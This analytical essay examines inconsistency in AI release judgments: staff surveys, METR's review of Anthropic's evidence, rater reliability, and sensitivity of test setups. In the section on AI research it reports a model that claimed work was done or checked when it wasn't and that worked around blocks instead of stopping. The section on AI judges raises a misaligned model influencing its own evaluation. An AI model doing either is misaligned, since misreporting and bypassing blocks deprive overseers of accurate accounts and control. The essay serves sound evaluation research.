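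A majority of a committee can also accept every reason for a decision and still vote against it, as Kornhauser and Sager (2004) explain for courts with several judges. Suppose a model may be released only if its refusals hold up under attack and its monitoring catches abusers. One reviewer accepts both claims, a second accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. Two of the three accept each claim, so the committee releases the model if it votes on the claims separately. But only one reviewer accepts both, so the committee withholds the model if it votes directly on release. Two developers whose reviewers held identical views could therefore make opposite decisions because they used different voting methods.

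### Procedures meant to reduce noise

Committee members are often advised to write down their judgments before they talk. The reviewers in the 2017 panel study did this, but they gave their final scores after the discussion, and those scores differed more between panels than the panels' average written scores did. Averaging the written scores and skipping the meeting would therefore have produced more consistent results in that study. According to Erosheva and colleagues, the American Institute of Biological Sciences decides in roughly this way, averaging three reviewers' scores with no panel discussion. These findings don't show which method picks better research. Without a meeting, the one reviewer who noticed a broken proof may never get to tell the others. A developer could keep the meeting for exchanging evidence and collect private scores again afterwards, but these studies didn't test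 this.

Scoring components separately is more popular than the evidence justifies. In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, reviewers agreed less about each component than about the whole. In the first phase, the intraclass correlation was between 0.35 and 0.50 for the separate criteria and 0.54 for the overall rating. In the second phase, no criterion exceeded 0.23, and the overall rating was at 0.25. Separate scores can still help to locate a disagreement, and combining several noisy scores may cancel some of the noise. But someone has to decide how to combine them, and that choice can reverse the verdict, as in the example with refusals and monitoring.

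The same study found that ranking applications was more reliable than rating them. The correlation was 0.59 for rankings and 0.54 for ratings in the first phase, and 0.38 and 0.25, respectively, in the second. A ranking removes differences in strictness, but a developer can't use it to determine whether even the safest model on the list is safe enough.

Choosing different reviewers may not help much either. Hesselberg and colleagues examined whether reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, among other factors, were associated with disagreement at the four Norwegian funders, and most of the effects were small.

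Few studies of noise reduction can measure both accuracy and consistency. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, could do so because they chose a task with known answers. They asked 643 people recruited online to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments, then to review their estimates in one of five ways. They measured each person's error as the distance between their estimates and the listed prices, and inconsistency as the distance between their estimates and the average of everyone's estimates.

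| How people reviewed their estimates | Reduction in error | Reduction in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, without help | No clear change | No clear change |
| One at a time, with a computer's price estimate | $105,000 | $122,000 |
| In random pairs | No clear change | No clear change |
| In pairs they had ordered differently from most people | $33,000 | $26,000 |
| In such pairs, and told about the difference | $28,000 | $26,000 |

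Having the same person look again made almost no difference. The computer's estimates worked best, but the researchers had trained the program on actual prices, and release decisions have no equivalent of a known price. Selecting pairs for review required only other people's opinions. The researchers had 20 people compare each of 1,000 pairs of apartments, and trained a program to predict which apartment most people would consider more expensive. Each participant then reviewed pairs where their own estimates implied the opposite order. Telling participants about the conflict had no significant effect beyond that of showing them the pair.

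A developer could copy this method by asking reviewers to reconsider pairs of models that they had ranked differently from most of their colleagues. That would probably make the reviewers more consistent, but whether it made them more accurate would depend on how often the majority was right. In the apartment study, the program trained on popular opinion put 88.5% of pairs in the right order, so participants who moved towards the majority view usually moved towards the right answer. They were also amateurs working alone, and experts who have to defend a judgment in front of colleagues may respond differently. Nobody knows how often the majority would be right about dangerous models.

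### If every developer used the same procedure

A procedure that makes one company's committees consistent could make the whole industry consistent if every company adopted it. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that conference committees would agree perfectly and choose badly if they always picked the papers with the most references. They add that when mistakes are unavoidable, some variation keeps one type of paper from losing every time.

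With dangerous models, the trade-off is less simple. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same hidden danger, and each developer's review has a 10% chance of missing it. If they use one procedure and always make the same mistakes, there is a 10% chance that all five release their models and a 90% chance that none do. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the danger is only 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. The expected number of dangerous releases is 0.5 in both cases.

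So if a single release is enough to cause the catastrophe, different procedures look worse on these figures. When developers use different procedures and one misses the danger, another has almost certainly found it, but that helps only if it warns the others before they release.

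## How much do the judgments behind AI release decisions vary?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The survey came close to a noise audit, since several people answered the same question about the same model and a release decision depended on their answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its tests and risks, reports that eleven people said the model was unlikely to replace such a researcher even after three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. Three said it was likely to with those improvements, and two thought it could already do the job.

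Sixteen people form 120 pairs. In 55 of those pairs (11 × 5), one person said "unlikely" and the other didn't, so the initial pairwise disagreement was 46%. Counting "likely with improvements" and "already possible" as different answers adds 6 disagreeing pairs and raises the figure to 51%.

The same document also has a much more uniform result, that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become such a replacement within three months. Anthropic had contacted the five participants who gave an answer other than "unlikely", and then counted none of them as dissenters.

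### What the sixteen people disagreed about

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Automated tests could no longer show whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, because its results were above most of the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule that out. Anthropic therefore based its determination "primarily" on the survey.

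The company hadn't decided in advance how many dissenters would be too many, though it broadly expected a model above the threshold to get many yes answers from most or all parts of the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination, so the 46% measures disagreement in one of the things they considered, not how often two other executives would have decided differently.

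Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people's jobs rather than inconsistency. In a noise audit, everyone would have judged the same job. Here, each person answered for their own field of work, and Anthropic had deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance as well as research. If the model could replace a beginner in one team but not in another, two people could give opposite answers and both be right. The same problem affects their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%.

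A company could also get a different result by surveying different people, even if each person's judgments were consistent. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, who reported larger gains. Anthropic worried that these users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but it also accepted that people who have hardly used a model are badly placed to judge it.

### The follow-up conversations

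Anthropic went back to the five because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their view on replacement. Some, for example, thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's later use of the survey and found that the company had counted one of the five as a negative response, although that person had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but it isn't the same as saying "unlikely". The accurate count was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who didn't say.

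Among those fifteen, pairwise disagreement was zero. The figure fell from 46% without anyone needing to learn anything new about the model, because the conversations were about what the question meant. If the five had misread the question, the first count exaggerated the disagreement and the follow-up corrected it. But people who answer "unlikely" can misread a question too, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it checked the other eleven.

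An invented example that matches the first count illustrates the effect of checking only one side. Suppose ten of the sixteen really think a replacement is unlikely and six think it likely. Two of the ten misread the question and answer "likely", while three of the six misread it and answer "unlikely". The first count is then 11 "unlikely" to 5 "likely". If the company contacts everyone, it corrects all five mistakes and gets 10 to 6. If it contacts only the five who answered "likely", it corrects two mistakes and gets 13 to 3, which is further from what people believe than the first count was.

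### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the survey again when it argued in a Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) but considered the evidence inadequate.

Its most damaging criticism is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have ticked this box, and the survey would have recorded perfect agreement. Even a unanimous result would therefore support only the claim that a replacement was less likely than not, which is much weaker than a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.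 Percentages would also have shown how much the fifteen staff members' estimates differed.

METR doubts that staff can estimate such chances well. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it sceptical of people's own reports about AI and their work. It is especially sceptical when people have barely used a model and have to guess how much more it could do with better tools.

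The wording of the survey may have pushed people towards "unlikely" as well. The title named the safety level at issue, and the opening sentence said that the survey was one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The heading over the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Designers of noise audits try to keep participants from knowing the purpose to avoid this kind of influence. METR treats the framing as a minor issue. If the wording moved everyone in the same direction, the effect would be hard to detect afterwards, because it would add bias without adding spread. It may even have reduced the visible disagreement by moving a few people from just above 50% to just below.

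METR also classes the follow-up as a minor issue. It thinks employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

METR also lists the small sample as a minor issue. Even if all 16 people had answered "unlikely", a fair number of staff could still have disagreed. If 17% did, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. If we take the original five dissenters at face value, the share of staff who agreed with them could plausibly be between 11% and 59%.

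Even if the survey had been better and all sixteen staff had correctly ruled out full replacement, the danger could still have been present. METR points out that AI could greatly speed up AI research without completely replacing any researcher. People might keep choosing the direction of research while AI systems write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the Risk Report alone. It accepted the conclusion because, after the release, it had tested the model itself and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. The executives who approved the release in February had no such record. Anthropic and METR reached the same verdict, but comparing only their verdicts would miss a serious disagreement about whether the original evidence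 justified it.

METR's review is one of the few published cases of outsiders judging a developer's risk argument in such detail, but it wasn't an independent second judgment. The reviewers knew Anthropic's conclusion from the start and exchanged drafts with the company for about a month, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. These arrangements would tend to bring the two sides' judgments closer, so the criticisms that remained deserve more weight than they would from a hostile critic. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a review.

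METR's verdict on one point also depended on a small change to the report. METR reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April and found a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In a second version of the review, which assumed some corrections, METR had no issue with the presentation, mainly because it expected Anthropic to add that one person had never directly answered.

### From sixteen opinions to one

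Anthropic included a staff survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and ran another for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. Anthropic reports that of the 18 people who answered the second survey, one thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance of getting one with three months' work on the surrounding software. If the other 13 thought it less likely, then 65 (13 × 5) of the 153 possible pairs of respondents disagreed about whether the chance was at least 50%.

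| Survey | People | Already a replacement | Possibly within three months | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 16 | 2 | 3 | 46% |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 15, plus one without a direct answer | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 | 42% |

The first and last rows are very similar, though the panels and the wording may have differed. Anthropic didn't hold clarifying conversations after the second survey, but it suspected that they would have lowered the numbers, as they had before. That may be right, but this time the company was estimating the effect of a correction it hadn't made.

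Anthropic described the results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos The System Card*, objected that this was the wrong test. As a commenter on his post understood him, he thought the company should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being a replacement, and they weren't. This is a good objection, because a split of 13 to 5 fits either possibility. The results should be judged by how much more likely that split would be under one possibility than the other. Estimating this requires specifying the split expected from a model that was a replacement, and "many affirmative responses" is too vague.

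By then the survey also mattered less, because Anthropic had rewritten its threshold. The new threshold concerned whether a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. The old question of whether a model could replace a beginner still had some use for the first criterion, since a model that can't do that can't replace the whole staff. It was less useful for the second, for the reason METR had given about Opus 4.6.

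Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because the model didn't seem close to being able to substitute for the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic calls this "a qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer", based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. It adds that the basis for the judgment is inherently hard to make clear to outsiders. The officer may have been better informed than any of the 18 people in the survey, but readers can't tell whether another officer would have reached the same judgment.

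Anthropic mostly avoided the difficulty with the next two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It judged that neither was more capable than Mythos Preview, so the earlier conclusion could cover them too. That saves work, but it also means several releases can depend on the same officer's judgment.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, went beyond Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had to make a new judgment. In the system card's section on AI research, Anthropic gives examples of failures from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, but reports no staff survey. Claude searched the records for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, and Anthropic grouped the results. In 41 of the 886 cases, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping.

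These examples are better evidence than a bare "unlikely", because readers can judge for themselves how serious each failure is. In one, the model told a user that a production release was healthy after checking only one kind of error, while tens of thousands of errors of another kind piled up. But Anthropic picked the examples to show where the model falls short, and human researchers make mistakes too. Sixteen members of staff might disagree about how often a model can make mistakes and still count as a substitute. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, also has headings for the model's shortcomings and for measures of how much it speeds up research, but none for a survey.

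Staff opinions would be useful now because the judgments are getting harder. After the conversations about Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". Mythos 5 was near another threshold, for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons. As evidence that it had crossed, Anthropic cites an exercise in which general biologists using the model outperformed plant disease specialists on a problem from the specialists' own field. Experts who probed the model also called it the strongest they had evaluated. The evidence against is that the model rarely proposed ideas that reviewers considered new and tended to carry out flawed plans instead of challenging them.

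Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Two careful reviewers could accept every item on both lists and still disagree because one gave more weight to the exercise and the other to the lack of new ideas, which would be pattern noise. The company published its reasons in unusual detail but only a single verdict, so outsiders can't tell how close a vote would have been.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

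Better measurements exist for a narrower kind of safety judgment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate the same AI answers to people with mental health problems. Developers use ratings like these, often from only a handful of specialists, to train models, build safety filters and decide whether to deploy a system.

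The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. The messages covered dangers such as encouraging suicide, going along with delusions and supporting drug use. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 messages. Each psychiatrist rated all 360 answers on eight safety and quality factors, using shared instructions and a rubric that the team had calibrated.

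The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the psychiatrists' ratings that reflects differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor. Jafari and colleagues give 0.40 as the usual minimum. If these values describe single raters, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a developer would have to average ratings from about 8 psychiatrists to reach 0.75 on the most reliable factor, and from about 32 on the least reliable. On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than expected by chance.

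A correlation can be low because the cases are much alike, and the answers from leading models may all have been fairly good. But some psychiatrists also gave consistently higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A gap that large could easily decide whether an answer passes.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and agreed most about answers on attention deficit disorder. The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, since the safety rules for suicide are clearer. They suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk and disagreed about how firmly a chatbot should direct someone in danger. If so, the ratings combine the psychiatrists' beliefs about harm with how much risk they would accept.

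In interviews, each psychiatrist explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and that averaging the ratings would erase it. The psychiatrists repeatedly differed in the same direction, which is good evidence against carelessness. The interviews are weaker evidence that their approaches caused the disagreement. Only one person held each approach, so nobody can separate its effect from that person's habits, and people can usually give a coherent account of ratings they have already made.

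The researchers are only partly right to claim that a larger pool of raters wouldn't resolve the problem. Averaging more psychiatrists' ratings would make the result steadier, even if every difference between them were principled, because each person's philosophy would count for less. But the average would depend on which philosophies were common in the pool, and a developer would still have to decide whether to set its safety standard that way.

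The study covered judgments of individual answers rather than decisions about releasing a whole model. Reviewers of a model can discuss the evidence and ask for more, which may help them agree more. But the study provides no evidence that high stakes or professional training alone produce agreement.

### Different dossiers about the same model

In all of these comparisons, people judged a finished model or a finished answer. But testers produce the numbers in a dossier, and another team might have produced different ones. A noise audit in which everyone judges the same dossier would not measure this variation.

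Test results sometimes vary for trivial reasons. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that the results depended on the type of processor each run happened to use, so it repeated the test for recent models on a single type.

| Model | Earlier speed-up | Speed-up on fixed hardware | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
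| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× | −0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× | +2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3× | 35.5× | +59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× | +46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× | +43% |

Before the correction, Opus 4.6 looked better than Sonnet 4.6 at this task, and afterwards it looked worse. Reporting added further variation. The card for Sonnet 4.6 had printed 16.5× by mistake, and the card for Mythos Preview gives that model 51.9×, which matches neither figure in the table. No release depended on these differences, since all five models were far above the test's threshold of a fourfold speed-up and Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests for its verdicts. If the threshold had been 40×, however, whether Opus 4.7 exceeded it would have depended on the choice of processor.

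The software around a model can affect its test results more than the processor does. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to make a small, heavily used piece of code run faster. It achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up. Anthropic considers a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work, so only the second result passed that threshold. The company disclosed both results and took the higher one as a sign that better tools might bring out more ability. A team that hadn't thought of the experimental set-up would, in good faith, have reported only the lower, more reassuring result.

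Tests with people are at least as sensitive to the set-up. Anthropic asked groups of biologists to use a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and experts counted the critical failures in each protocol. The groups had different amounts of time.

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
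| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of why Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful than the older Opus 4.5. Failures fell consistently as the number of extra days increased. After further analysis and advice from experts, the company had also lowered its threshold for alarm from fewer than 4.5 failures to fewer than 1.8. Opus 4.6 was safely above both limits, but a model with an average of three failures would have been alarming under the old limit and not under the new one.

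Outside testers face similar choices. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its deployment. METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates for Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, a difference of about 24 times, depending on how it scored cheating. More tests wouldn't remove the difference, because whether a model that cheats has shown the ability is partly a matter of definition.

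The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, got a comparable result when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one may be more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker would use whatever software worked best.

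Reviewers can handle such ranges if the dossier includes the full range and an explanation of it. If it includes only one figure, they may agree closely and never learn that their agreement depended on a choice the testers made.

### AI systems as judges

One response to human inconsistency is to have an AI system do the judging. Developers already do this for parts of a dossier. Anthropic, for example, had Claude search the 886 uses of Mythos 5 for failures. An AI judge can read far more than a panel of experts and doesn't get tired, but it can still give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

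In an October 2026 wargaming study, researchers had AI judges assess 378 actions, then repeated the judging to measure how often the judgments changed. Under one procedure, 2.9% to 6.1% of them changed, compared with 13.5% to 15.9% under another. How an AI judge is set up can therefore affect its stability considerably.

If each action has one correct judgment, the average error rate must be at least half the rate at which judgments change, as with pairs of human reviewers. That minimum is about 7% to 8% for the less stable procedure and 1.5% to 3% for the more stable one. The more stable procedure could still have the higher error rate, because a mistake repeated every time doesn't count as a change.

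A judge that gives more consistent answers can also make more mistakes. In a hypothetical example, two judges each assess 100 models. The first always gives the same answers and is always wrong about the same 10 models. The second has a 5% chance of error on each model, and its errors are independent from one run to the next. Two runs of the first judge never differ, while two runs of the second differ on an average of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the models. Anyone who chose the judge that was more consistent across runs would pick the first, which makes twice as many mistakes on average.

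Repeated runs also help only with the second judge. If a developer runs that judge three times and takes the majority verdict, its error rate falls from 5% to 0.7%. The first judge is still wrong about the same 10 models after a thousand runs. In noise audit terms, rerunning one judge measures only occasion noise. To detect level or pattern noise, a developer needs different judges, such as models from other companies or human experts. Even these judges may share a mistake if they learned from similar material.

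Caution is also needed when a model helps to judge itself or a close relative, because a misaligned model that competently influenced the evaluation would give the same reassuring answer on every run. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software for the model's own tests and to analyse the results. It considered the risk small because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but it warned that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it.

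## What can be learned from past decisions that were each made only once?

In many courts, a single judge decides each case, so nobody finds out how another judge would have decided it. But a busy court handles thousands of cases and often assigns them to judges at random. Researchers can use the records of such a court to estimate a range for how often two judges would disagree about the same case.

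### How far apart two judges could be

Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of cases. If one judge approves 90% of applications and another approves 70%, any difference beyond chance must come from the judges. But we can't tell from this difference how often they would disagree about the same application.

Suppose both had judged the same 100 applications. They would disagree least if the first judge approved all 70 that the second approved and 20 more, which makes 20 disagreements. They would disagree most if they never refused the same application. The first judge would then refuse 10 and the second a different 30, which makes 40. So the true figure is somewhere between 20% and 40%. In general, if two judges approve shares *p* and *q* of their cases, Fischman shows that:

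|*p* − *q*| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*

In the example, the upper limit of 40% is 2 − *p* − *q*. When approvals are rare, the limit is *p* + *q* instead, so judges who approve 10% and 20% of cases can disagree about at most 30%. The range is widest when both judges approve half of the cases. They may then agree about every case or about none, so equal approval rates don't prove that judges are consistent.

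Justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the same cases, so Fischman could compare the range of possible disagreement rates with the actual rate. In the court's 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted for the liberal side 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Those figures are consistent with any rate of disagreement from 33% to 91%. The actual rate was 41%. Only Ginsburg voted for the liberal side in 37% of cases, and only Thomas did in 4% of cases.

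The true value was near the bottom of the range here, but Fischman warns against assuming that it usually is, even though judges presumably share some sense of which cases are strong. Parties tend to settle the clear cases before trial, and judges who agree about those may have no common view of the close ones that remain.

Researchers can sometimes narrow the range of possible disagreement by sorting cases into types. For example, a licensing body might assign AI models to its reviewers at random, half for a review of cyber risks and half for a review of biological risks. One reviewer approves 80% of the cyber cases and 100% of the biological ones, or 90% overall. Another approves 90% and 50%, or 70% overall. The two must disagree about 10% to 30% of the cyber cases and exactly 50% of the biological ones, which is 30% to 40% of all cases. That range is half as wide as the 20% to 40% implied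 by their overall approval rates alone.

Even so, the ranges are often too wide to show whether a reform has worked. If the range for disagreement was 20% to 40% before the licensing body retrained its reviewers and 15% to 35% afterwards, disagreement may have fallen, risen or stayed the same.

### From disagreement to error

Approval rates also set a minimum error rate, as the votes on a single dossier do, and that minimum depends on how many cases have only one right answer. If every application has one right answer and 80% deserve approval, the judges who approve 90% and 70% must each be wrong in at least 10% of cases. If 70% deserve approval, the second judge may make no errors, but the first must be wrong in at least 20% of cases. Whatever share deserves approval, the two judges' average error rate is at least 10%.

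Now suppose that 10% of applications are open, meaning that either decision would be acceptable, while 70% must be approved and 20% must be refused. A judge who makes no errors could then approve anywhere from 70% to 80%. The second judge's approval rate is within that range and the first judge's is 10 points above it, so the minimum average error falls to 5%. If 20% of applications are open, both judges may have made no errors.

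Fischman plots this minimum against the share of open cases. For these two judges, the line falls from 10% to zero as the open share rises from zero to 20%. The approval rates rule out any combination below the line but don't determine which of the others is true. Fischman's example is a court of seven judges whose approval rates run from 10% to 60%. Their average error is at least 12.9% if no cases are open. By the same calculation, it is at least 5.7% if a fifth are open, and it can be zero only if at least half are.

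The curve's advantage is that people can use it without first agreeing on how often the law gives a single answer. Those who believe every release decision has a right answer would look at one end of it, and those who agree with Kay that many don't would look further along, but both groups could accept the same calculation.

Fischman applied the method to the New York Immigration Court, which decides whether people who say they fear persecution at home may stay in the United States. To keep the cases similar, he used only the 2,593 cases decided in 2003 in which Chinese applicants had sought asylum before the government tried to deport them. Among judges who decided at least 50 of these cases, one granted asylum in 2% and another in 89%, and the others were spread fairly evenly in between.

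With rates like these, two judges picked at random would disagree on 29% to 52% of the cases. The judges got at least 20% of the cases wrong if every case had one right answer, and at least 10% wrong if a fifth of the cases were open. They could all have been faultless only if at least 84% of the cases were open, which few people would want to say about decisions that may send someone back to persecution.

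These figures come from an earlier draft of the article Fischman published in 2014. In the draft, he says he has not corrected a problem with the resampling technique he used to allow for chance, but he doesn't expect the correction to change much.

### A second look at the immigration courts

Researchers have long criticised the immigration courts because some judges grant asylum far more often than others. In the best-known study, *Refugee Roulette* (2007), one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Like Fischman, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) argue in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that such comparisons confuse a difference in approval rates with disagreement about cases. They also think that earlier researchers often compared the wrong judges. Two judges who served in different years could never have received the same case, and some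 judges may get more cases of a particular kind, such as those involving children. Comparing the most and least generous judges in a court also reveals little about a typical pair.

Auerbach and Sobel used applications filed from May 2007 to September 2014 in the 16 busiest courts. They compared the judge who first received each case with another who was holding hearings on the same day and so could have received it. They excluded about 10,000 cases with no such alternate, leaving 92,218. They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each of the two judges was to grant the application, given the applicant's nationality, language and family, the relevant dates, and the judge's background.

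From these estimates they calculated a range like Fischman's for each case. On average, a judge and an alternate would agree on between 62.7% and 88.4% of cases. To narrow this range, Auerbach and Sobel assume that both judges would respond in the same direction to evidence that the records omit, such as a convincing account of persecution. The judges would then agree at least as often as if they decided independently. Judges who approve 90% and 70% of cases would differ 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time if they decided independently, so the upper limit on their disagreement falls from 40% to 34%.

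How far agreement rises above that level depends on how much the unrecorded evidence matters. Auerbach and Sobel tried several values for the influence of that evidence, measured relative to the influence of the recorded facts.

| Assumption about the unrecorded evidence | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest possible agreement) | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| It has no shared influence on the judges | 73% | 27% |
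| It matters as much as the recorded facts | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| It matters three times as much | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| None (highest possible agreement) | 88.4% | 11.6% |

They prefer 78.2% because the records contain nothing about the merits of individual claims. They conclude that the sweeping criticism of immigration judges is "largely unsubstantiated".

That conclusion is more favourable than the numbers justify. At 78.2% agreement, a different judge would have reached a different result in more than one case in five, or about 20,000 of the 92,218. The preferred figure also assumes that judges respond to the same evidence in the same direction, which critics of the courts would dispute. Fischman suggests that some judges tend to believe applicants' accounts and others are far more sceptical. If a detailed story impresses one judge and seems rehearsed to another, the assumption doesn't hold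 for those two judges.

Two choices in the study probably make the judges look more alike than they were. Auerbach and Sobel attribute each result to the judge who first received the case, although another judge presided at the end in 28.7% of cases. This is a sensible precaution against bias from reassignment, but it blurs differences between judges. They also treat every result other than a grant as the same, so a judge who would have denied an application counts as agreeing with one who would have transferred it. Only 10.3% of applications ended in a denial, while 60.1% ended in withdrawal, abandonment or some other way, including transfer to another court.

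The study is largely consistent with Fischman's. He examined one court where judges differed unusually widely, and Auerbach and Sobel also find much less agreement there than their average, about 60% if the judges decide independently. Their average is higher partly because it includes courts that refuse nearly everyone. In West Los Angeles, where judges granted 8.8% of applications, average agreement would exceed 80% under the same assumption.

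### The case against kappa

Auerbach and Sobel also reject kappa as a way to judge institutions. Kappa discounts the agreement expected if two people decided independently of each other. But two judges with the same file would decide independently only if nothing in the file influenced them both, and Auerbach and Sobel see no reason to measure real agreement against such an unlikely situation.

They add that kappa can rank institutions in the opposite order from plain agreement. The two reviewers in the earlier example, who each approved 95 of 100 models, agreed on 90 but had a kappa of −0.05. Two reviewers who each approve 50 of 100 models and agree on 80 have a kappa of 0.60. The second pair has a much higher kappa, but a developer whose model it reviewed would be twice as likely to get different decisions from the two reviewers.

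This is a good argument for measuring how much the outcome depends on who decides the case. But one of the 16 courts had a grant rate of 0.00%, so its judges agreed almost perfectly, and they could have agreed as much by denying every case without reading it. Agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the approval rates.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AI releases have produced far fewer than 92,218 cases, but two decisions from April 2026 superficially resemble a natural experiment. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then found that both could complete the same simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model before Mythos Preview had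 done. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to the Axios article *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

If the two models were equally dangerous, one company seems to have withheld what the other released. Later evidence suggests that they weren't equal.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
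| 32-step attack, first results | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 32-step attack, later results | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Months ahead of the trend in cyber skills | 7 (range 3 to 13) | 3 (range 1 to 5) |

The first row comes from AISI's tests, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The later results are from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and involve a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 had failed that simulation.

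Ten attempts are too few to settle much. If two models had the same chance of success, a gap as large as 6 against 3 would still appear more than one time in three. The last row is better evidence because it combines about fifteen tests. It comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known software flaws into working attacks. However, the ranges for the two models overlap, and Epoch AI is less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws.

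Epoch AI also explains why people had thought the models were equal. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the tests that people first used to compare them, which hid the difference.

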